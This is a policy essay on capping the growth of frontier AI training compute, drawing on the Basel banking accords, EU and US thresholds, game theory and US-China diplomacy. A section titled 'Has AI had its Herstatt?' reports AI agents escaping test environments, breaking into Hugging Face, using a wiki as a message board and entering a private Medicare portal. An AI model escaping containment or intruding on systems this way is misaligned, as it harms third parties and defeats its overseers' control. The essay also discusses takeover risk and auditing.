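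A legal version could work with very little information. In annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the developer sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that would change if anyone altered them. The developer may then use the model only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model during that time, because blocking training would let algorithmic improvements build up unused. An auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

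*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that the public use a model for at least 90 days before its developer can use it for research, so that people outside the company can find problems with its alignment. This would expose far more faults than internal testing, but it would be a poor rule for a model that hackers could use to do harm, because the developer would have to either release it or never use it for research.

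Most critics of the waiting period think it is too weak. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers would keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. It also notes that Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports waiting periods but recommends longer ones. The table lists the estimates.

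| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on research share, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Dean and Larsen |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
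| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

These figures are not independent. Dean, Larsen and Lifland all work on the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model of AI progress. Lifland stresses that his numbers are medians of very wide distributions. The last row suggests that a limit on training runs may gain little time. In the model of AI progress, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by six weeks gains almost no time, because research continues, though Lifland suspects that the true delay is slightly longer. A growth limit would do more because it would last for years, but nobody appears to have estimated how much more.

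*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates share caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. The names are the LessWrong usernames of Lifland and Dean, who are judging a proposal from their own group. A share cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two, but would back whichever was much more politically feasible.

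Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about what should trigger a restriction. Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach a dangerous level of capability before their safety and security have improved enough. Lifland expects endless disputes over whether a model has reached that level, because the science of risk assessment is immature, and he prefers limits that apply regardless of how a model is assessed. Regulators who share his concern could agree on a compute cap more easily than on a safety judgement, although compute is a less direct measure of danger.

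### Auditing compute reports

All these limits depend on knowing how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen propose a reporting system with four steps:

1. **The company logs every job.** Each entry records who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and where relevant the model and data involved.
2. **It classifies the jobs.** People and AI classifiers sort them into capabilities research and other uses. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
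3. **It publishes the result.** A report might appear every two weeks, with the method, the likely error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities research.
4. **An outside auditor checks the report.** The auditor confirms that the records match what the company has claimed.

Lifland says the auditor has to verify both that the chips it can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no others. A waiting period needs the second check as much as a compute cap does, because a company could otherwise use the forbidden model on chips the auditor does not know about.

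Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. Executives might still lie, and staff might hide projects from their managers. Much of the risk involves no outright lie, since a company can classify doubtful work in its own favour or use compute that its reports don't cover. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry legal liability, for instance by making the reports part of a company's financial disclosures.

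If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, its effect depends on what regulators limit. If they limit the share used for capabilities research to 15%, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. If they cap training runs instead, suppose a company's chips can perform 10^28 FLOP a year. The unexplained 6% would be 6×10^26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4 needed but below the specimen's cap of 10^27 for January 2027, so the auditor could rule out a hidden run above the cap. But if the company's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and the cap only 2-fold, the unexplained 6% would exceed the cap in a little over two years, so auditors would have to become more accurate over time.

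## Could the limit be revised fast enough?

The Basel Committee took five years to agree on Basel II. If frontier training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would rise about 1,800-fold in that time. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, supervisors settled the main numbers of Basel III within two years, but even in two years compute would grow about 20-fold.

These multiples overstate the problem somewhat, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. If training runs grew only as fast as recent chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, they would grow about 98-fold over five years and 6-fold over two. The multiples also assume there is no cap. Once a cap is in force, it keeps rising at the agreed factor while the members negotiate, so the only effect of a delay is that the cap rises by the old factor instead of the new one. The last column of the table assumes the members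 want to cut the growth factor from 2 to 1.5.

| Agreement in Basel | Time taken | Growth without a cap, at 4.5-fold a year | Cap compared with an immediate cut from 2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Basel II | 6 months | 2.1-fold | 1.15 times as high |
| Main numbers of Basel III, after Lehman | 2 years | 20-fold | 1.8 times as high |
| Completion of Basel III | 3 years | 91-fold | 2.4 times as high |
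| Basel II | 5 years | about 1,800-fold | 4.2 times as high |

A slow committee would therefore cause most of the harm before its first agreement. Later delays would be tolerable as long as each computing operation provided about the same capability. But if algorithms began to improve 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, two years without a response would leave effective compute nine times higher than the members had intended.

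### How fast AI moved in 2026

METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow by about three-quarters during the 90 days that the Basel Committee normally allows for comments on a draft.

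METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a rule that took effect at a horizon of, say, 100 hours could therefore start more than four months too early or too late. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

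Pretraining loss is a second, more disputed measure of pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

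The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. If so, the steep stretch reflects catching up and should flatten out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training that loss does not measure. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts it.

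Two broader indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break. In December, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less closely than its main reports.

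The trend changed in February, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until late November, so a committee of outside regulators would have learned of the change nine months late and only then could have begun choosing between these explanations. Confidential reporting could shorten that lag considerably and would probably save more time than any change to the committee's voting rules.

### The thresholds already in law

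The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer can show otherwise. When lawmakers settled on this number in December 2023, it was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Google's Gemini Ultra. It is now about a hundredth of the total reported for GPT-6 Astra.

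The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware, but the threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the option of adding further thresholds.

The Commission would use a delegated act, a measure it adopts alone under a power lawmakers have given it. It first consults experts from every member state. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes that. An objection period of three to six months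 is slow for an emergency but quick by Basel standards. A compute cap that doubled every year would rise by 19% to 41% in that time.

In the United States, the main thresholds are in state law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A federal rule on exports, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26 and let the Commerce Department adjust the number. But a rule that an agency can easily update is also easy to abolish. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, four months after the Biden administration issued it.

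A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would train models for release, and that this share would be divided among large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Public models in April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
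| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% range for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Some of those models would fall outside the European and American rules, for example because their developers release only in China.

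The forecast assumes that developers keep spending most of their training compute on very large models. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that a threshold can also miss models that matter. Regulators might therefore need to lower a threshold for some purposes and raise it for others. A threshold that automatically tracked the size of the largest run would not do both.

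### A formula agreed in advance

The members could negotiate a rule once and let it produce each year's growth factor. Suppose they want effective compute to grow no more than 6-fold a year. If a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year, then the growth factor is

g = 6 ÷ a

If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the cap would double each year. It would grow 1.5-fold if they improve 4-fold, stay the same if they improve 6-fold, and shrink by a third if they improve 9-fold.

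Other proposals also set the response in advance, as Pachocki's common limits do with their monitoring milestones. The think tank IFP wants "if-then" rules for AI systems that automate AI research. Officials would set thresholds, and crossing one would trigger incentives to move compute and staff from that research to uses such as building applications.

The main weakness is the measurement. A formula tied to OpenAI's loss data would have tightened the limit sharply in 2026, while one tied to either capability index would not have. Loss could still be useful as an early warning, since Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers split text into units in different ways and train on different data, so Mowshowitz expects their loss scores to be hard to compare. Members that wanted a looser limit would argue about a instead of g. Bank supervisors also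 had a formula for the countercyclical buffer, and they were right to ignore it in 2020.

### A factor that lapses

The Basel Committee's old standard stays in force until every member accepts a new one, so delay helps those who prefer the old standard. A compute committee could reverse this by giving each growth factor an expiry date. If the members failed to renew it, the cap would stop growing, and developers that wanted larger runs would press their governments to agree.

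But any single member could then freeze the cap by refusing to renew, or demand concessions on something unrelated. Governments also sometimes let a deadline pass even when nobody likes the result. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts meant to be so unattractive that both parties would compromise to avoid them. They did not compromise, and the cuts began in March 2013.

A milder fallback would make the threat less useful. If the factor dropped from 2 to 1.5 instead of to 1, a cap of 2×10^27 FLOP would rise to 3×10^27 after a year without agreement, compared with 4×10^27 after a renewal. In an emergency, the simplest fallback may be a complete stop. AI Futures Project puts a temporary pause first among its options because it is relatively simple to enforce, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models.

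### A band for national authorities

The committee could instead agree on a range, say 1.5 to 2.5, and let each national authority choose a factor within it, as with the countercyclical buffer. An authority that saw a danger could then tighten its limit the same week without waiting for the others.

Competition would probably push most countries to the top of the range. Most Basel Committee members had a countercyclical buffer of zero when the pandemic began, even though raising it carried far less risk of losing an industry to a rival than choosing a low compute cap would. The gap between countries' caps would also grow quickly. After three years, a cap that grew by a factor of 2.5 a year would be 15.6 times its starting level, compared with 3.4 times for one that grew by a factor of 1.5.

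The band would work best if each country's factor applied to all training on its territory and to its companies' training abroad. The United States could then slow most of the world's frontier training on its own, because most of the hardware is there, while a lower factor in France would affect very little. But the Federal Reserve has never raised its countercyclical capital buffer above zero, so there is little reason to expect an American authority to use the band.

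### A small technical group

Many governments already let a few experts set interest rates. At the Bank of England, nine people set the rate by majority vote eight times a year, to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. A similar group could set the growth factor every quarter. Amodei accepts something close to this at the national level, since he would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period for new models.

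Such a technical group would have much worse information than a central bank, which gets official inflation figures every month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range might justify a small change to the growth factor, and the high end a drastic one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The group would need that evidence and the right to share it with governments, including rivals of the developer's home country.

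It would also need staff. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The larger problem is authority, because governments that insist on consensus in Basel would be very unlikely to let seven foreigners decide how large a model their companies may train.

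They might accept a narrower version. A formula would set the factor each year. The group could lower it but not raise it, and the cut would expire after six months unless the members confirmed it. If the group stopped growth altogether when the cap stood at 2×10^27 FLOP, the cap after six months would still be 2×10^27 instead of about 2.8×10^27. Developers would lose half a year of growth if the decision was mistaken, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of being able to act within days.

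### Could national law follow automatically?

Even an instant decision by the committee would achieve little if each country then needed years to adopt it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that legislation moves "very slowly" while AI advances rapidly. One reader of AI Futures Project's plan commented that no US statute mentions frontier training runs or capability caps and that Congress could not pass one in time. This is a strong objection to relying on a first statute, but it applies less to later revisions, whose speed depends on what the first statute delegates.

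The quickest method would be a law that automatically adopts whatever number the committee publishes, but this would be legally risky in the United States. In 2006, a federal appeals court heard a case in which an environmental group tried to enforce decisions that countries had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The court held that these later decisions were not enforceable law, partly because letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems. The Protocol's members can tighten some limits by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them after about six months. But governments accepted that procedure when they ratified the treaty, and a network of regulators has no treaty.

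Congress could avoid much of the problem by writing the formula into the statute and having an agency calculate the limit. Federal agencies already raise their civil fines for inflation every January, and the law lets them skip public comment because they have almost no discretion. Algorithmic progress has no official index, however, so an agency applying a compute formula would have more discretion, and a developer could challenge its estimate in court.

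Without a formula, each new factor would normally have to go through full rulemaking, with a month or two for comments and at least 30 days between the final rule and its effective date. A regulator can skip some of these steps for good cause. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened a leverage requirement for large banks with immediate effect and took comments afterwards. Banks had no reason to sue because the change favored them, but a developer that had planned a larger training run would have a strong reason to challenge a tighter compute limit.

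The EU could revise the limit through delegated acts, but under its treaties only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a law. The two institutions would probably have to set the permitted range themselves and delegate only the choice of a number within it. Some EU laws also have an urgent procedure, in which a delegated act applies at once and lapses if either institution objects. The AI Act has no such procedure for its threshold, so a compute law would have to include one.

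Legislators may not want so much flexibility. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, the Commission suggested starting the rules for high-risk systems when technical standards were ready. According to *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*, the Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, because companies could plan around them.

### The case against frequent revision

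Companies would want the same certainty about a compute cap. A large data centre usually takes one to three years to plan and build, and developers order chips long before they use them. If regulators could change the growth factor every quarter, a developer might pay for a cluster designed for one enormous training run and then find that the run had become illegal.

This is a real burden, but a smaller one than banks face. A bank that falls short of a higher requirement has to raise capital or shrink, and both take time. A developer can obey a lower factor by training a smaller model, and it can use the spare chips to serve customers or run experiments. The specimen standard would also protect runs already under way, because it holds each run to the cap in force on the day the run began. If regulators gave a year's notice before cutting the factor from 2 to 1.5, the cap would end up a third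 higher than after an immediate cut. That is acceptable for routine changes, but a sudden jump in algorithmic progress would require a faster response. Regulators should therefore give long notice before raising the factor and little or none before an emergency cut. This reverses the countercyclical buffer, which gives banks notice before tightening but not before loosening.

Lobbying is the more serious objection. Each reset would give companies and governments another chance to weaken the limit, and the American dispute over the last part of Basel III shows how much a national authority can change its position between proposals. Developers close to the cap would ask for a higher factor, while those far below it would gain from a lower one. Their advice would be hard to separate from their interests. Karpf made this point about Amodei's first call for a slowdown, which came while Anthropic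 was preparing to go public and, in Karpf's view, winning the race.

Reopening a law can also produce delay instead of better rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The original AI Act took about three years, from its proposal in 2021 to its publication in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. European legislators can evidently act quickly when industry wants a postponement, but there is less reason to expect them to tighten a limit as quickly when industry opposes it.

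## Why did governments go along with Basel, and would they with a compute limit?

The twelve countries behind Basel I had no legal duty to accept it, and it required some of their banks to raise expensive new capital. Political scientists have argued since 1989 about why the countries agreed anyway. They disagree mainly about how much regulators learned from one another, how far the United States and Britain forced the other countries to agree, and how much regulators were trying to solve problems at home.

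### Rival explanations of Basel I

A bank with little capital can undercut its competitors. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks that each hold $100 in assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders demand a 50% return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. Governments wanted competitive banks and often loosened their rules to get them, which undermined their efforts to cooperate.

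Kapstein thinks they overcame this through market pressure, leadership by powerful states and "consensual knowledge", a common understanding of the risks. The supervisors did learn a lot from one another, but they had compared capital rules for a decade without agreeing on a minimum, so learning alone cannot explain the accord.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, puts more weight on power. The American market was so large that US regulators could change their rules without waiting for other countries, which then had to decide whether to follow. With bank capital they had good reason to, because banks lend heavily to one another. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks made up about 58% of the assets of banks in countries that reported to the BIS. Once the main financial centres had a clear standard, a bank from a country without one looked like a riskier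 borrower. By some accounts Simmons cites, Japan, Germany and France accepted the American and British scheme because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the accord was closer to coercion. In their view it offered no joint gains, because American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Suppose the old situation was worth 3 to Japan and joining the accord was worth 2, while staying out when New York and London applied the standard was worth 1. Once the United States and Britain had made their deal, Japan could no longer keep the old situation, so its best option was to join.

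American politicians were under real pressure, as the nine largest US banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Oatley says that when the banks complained about Japanese competition, Congress tied higher capital requirements at home to an international agreement. This somewhat overstates the link, since American regulators had set their own minimums by 1985. The claim about joint gains also goes too far, because Japan won a large concession on unrealised share gains, and dozens of countries that Washington had no particular wish to weaken later adopted the standard.

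Singer (2004) argues in *Capital Rules* that regulators get into political trouble if banks fail, but also if strict rules make the country's banks lose business. An international standard can ease both problems, so he expects regulators to seek one when confidence in their banks is falling and foreign competitors face laxer rules. American bank regulators were in that position in the mid-1980s. Securities regulators also negotiated over capital rules from 1988 to 1992 but failed to agree, and the American securities regulator saw little reason to give up its own rules.

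Singer best explains why the United States wanted an agreement, and Simmons best explains why other countries followed. The shared knowledge among supervisors that Kapstein describes helps explain why they had a workable text ready when the politics changed.

### What networks of regulators can settle

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known general case for regulator networks in *A New World Order* (2004). She argues that they are quick and flexible, and that they combine persuasion with legal power. Officials can only persuade one another within the network, but they can use whatever legal powers they have at home to carry out what they agreed.

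Regulators can also help one another acquire the powers they need. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission signs a cooperation agreement with a foreign regulator that lacks the necessary authority, it generally asks that regulator to obtain legislation granting it. In competition law, the United States preferred a network to a treaty because it disagreed with important trading partners and had much to lose in negotiations. Slaughter acknowledges that she is generalising from clusters of examples and that others will have to test her claims.

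Pierre-Hugues Verdier examined regulatory networks in banking, securities and competition law, and summarised the results in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). Networks did fairly well where countries wanted the same thing, such as catching securities fraud or avoiding delays in reviewing international mergers. They did badly where a standard created winners and losers or where someone gained by breaking it. Regulators answer to politicians and industries at home. They also usually lack the authority to bargain across subjects, so a banking official can't offer lower tariffs in return for stricter capital rules. The members therefore weaken the standard, or the powerful ones impose the standard they prefer. In Verdier's account, Basel I raised capital in the early 1990s, but banks gradually obtained looser rules from their national regulators, and the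 committee could do little about it.

*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks, listing bank capital among their achievements, along with accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation. The large rise in bank capital after 2010 supports that view. However, the G20's leaders pressed for Basel III, so it is weak evidence of what a network can do by itself.

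### Two games

Game theory makes Verdier's distinction more precise. In the tables below, two countries choose at the same time. Each cell lists country A's payoff, then country B's, and higher numbers are better. The first table shows a coordination game.

| | B adopts the common standard | B keeps its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the common standard** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A keeps its own rules** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

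If both countries have adopted the standard, one that returns to its own rules sees its payoff drop from 3 to 1. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the agreement needs no enforcement. But the outcome where both keep their own rules is also stable, because a country that adopts the standard alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Somebody has to get the others to adopt it, as the United States and Britain did in 1987.

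The second table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by breaking the agreement.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A exceeds the cap** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies with the cap, A gets 4 by exceeding it and 3 by complying. If B exceeds the cap, A gets 1 by exceeding it and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both exceed it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

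A penalty can change the result. If exceeding the cap always brings a penalty greater than 1, such as sanctions, a country does best to comply whatever the other does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2. Repetition can also help, because a country that cheats gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year if the agreement then collapses. The threat of collapse deters cheating only if the other side notices quickly and the first year's gain is not decisive.

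### Which game is compute growth?

Bank capital rules had elements of both games. Investors and other banks could see a bank's capital ratio and charged banks with low ratios more for funding, so countries had a reason to keep the 8% minimum. Outsiders could not easily see whether a bank's model underestimated defaults, so banks gained by cheating on their models. This may be why the 8% minimum survived while the risk weights used to calculate the ratios became less reliable.

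Some countries have set capital requirements above the Basel III minimum. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, point out that this contradicts the usual prediction of a race to the bottom. In their model, stricter rules improve the quality of a country's own banks and push risks onto foreign taxpayers, which gives a government that would have to rescue its banks a selfish reason to be strict.

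Market pressure would work against a compute limit, because most of an AI company's customers prefer the more capable model, whereas a bank's lenders prefer a bank with more capital. If American developers kept to a cap, a foreign developer that ignored it would gain customers. Simmons compares this kind of case to economic sanctions, which raise the profits of anyone still willing to trade with the target. She expects agreement only if the dominant country applies open political pressure, often through an international body. Verdier's example is offshore financial centres, which attract business because their rules are lax. Powerful countries had to coerce them through bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

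The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits compute growth better, at least for now. But its payoffs depend on what governments believe. If a government thought racing ahead alone might destroy its own country, it might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. Each side would then prefer to comply as long as the other did, as in the coordination game. Scher and colleagues hold roughly this view, since they expect a premature superintelligence to lead to human extinction no matter who builds it. Whether an agreement could enforce itself may therefore depend on how dangerous governments think AI is.

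Lax regulation in one country would also harm other countries more in AI than in banking. Losses at a badly supervised bank reach other countries mainly through its branches and debts, which those countries can restrict. A single AI developer could release a model that causes harm everywhere, and other governments would have little chance of keeping it out. On this view, a compute cap may be worthless if even one important country does not join.

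How serious this is depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five developers, each in a different country, each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If none is restrained, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If four stop and one continues, it is 10%, so partial restraint greatly reduces the risk. But suppose the danger comes from the first model to reach some level of capability. Then the others can only delay it until the fastest developer outside the agreement reaches that level. If that developer's largest training run uses a tenth of the compute of the leader's and grows 5-fold a year, it will take about 17 months to reach the leader's present size, or less if the developer can copy the leader's methods.

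Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. These delays would be useful if somebody used them to make AI safer or to bring in more countries, but if nobody did and the developers that stopped were the most careful ones, the delays would be harmful.

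### What would replace access to London and New York?

International banks needed to do business in New York or London. The closest equivalent for AI is access to advanced chips, since most frontier developers need chips that American companies design. The United States could supply these chips only to countries that adopt the cap. Most countries outside China would probably accept, since they have few frontier developers for a cap to restrict.

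China would be much harder to persuade because the United States already withholds its best chips, so it cannot threaten to take them away. It could instead offer to relax its export controls, which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists among President Xi Jinping's top requests at his September summit with Trump. A trade of chips for a verified cap is therefore conceivable, but China would keep the chips if the agreement broke down, making it easier to exceed the cap suddenly. Rented computing capacity would be safer to offer because the supplier can cut it off at once.

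The United States, however, tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power, including rented capacity, to Chinese companies. The controls slow Chinese developers now, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, so the United States may have less to offer in a few years.

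Controlling access to customers gives regulators weaker leverage. The EU can withdraw a model from its market, which matters to a company with many European customers but far less to a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, or one that uses its best model only for its own research.

Countries may also resent the pressure. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. AI regulators in developing countries therefore already have a rival body to join, which countries that disliked Basel I did not, although it can't offer them American chips.

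### Has AI had its Herstatt?

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Parrack also reports that the agents took over a German software wiki, used it as a message board, and got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

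The resemblance to Herstatt is fairly close. In both cases, a failure at one company crossed borders and exposed a gap in supervision, and governments reacted within months. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee in 1974, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026.

However, bank supervisors largely agreed on the lessons of Herstatt, and the consensual knowledge Kapstein describes is missing for AI. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a different lesson. When his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model. Delangue thinks the larger danger is that a few companies and countries control AI.

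A compute cap would also be an odd response to these incidents, because the agents were already trained and the failures were in how OpenAI contained and monitored them. Such events make a stronger case for incident reporting and supervision inside companies. Herstatt's collapse did not produce a capital standard either. That took another 14 years and a debt crisis. With AI, there may not be a second crisis that is serious enough to make legislators act but still possible to recover from.

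### Can agencies settle this between Washington and Beijing?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not through AI regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the September summit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI.

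In public, Trump said almost the opposite. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Hours later, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

The following day, the White House announced the incident channel and a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's version is nearly identical but uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, according to quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*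 that neither side had said what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other.

At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these commitments limits the development of AI.

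The Basel Committee's founders had an easier task because they were mostly military allies dealing with a specialist subject. A limit on frontier training affects weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, so neither the American nor the Chinese president is likely to leave it to a standards institute or an internet regulator.

However, leaders can make trades that regulators cannot. The Shenzhen talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. A government that lost from a compute limit could receive something in return, which would solve the problem Verdier found in networks. But a trade dispute over something like soybeans could then end the limit. Leaders would do better to settle the main bargain and leave the yearly numbers to specialists, who could keep meeting when relations were bad.

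### Starting at home

The United States could also limit its own developers before China agrees to anything. AI Futures Project's plans once put international coordination first, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal, so China would slow down too.

AI Futures Project would let the American limit depend on what China does, as in the repeated game described above. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China accelerated. In an illustrative example, American regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The remaining risk is enormous, which is one reason the group wants to move to international limits as early as possible.

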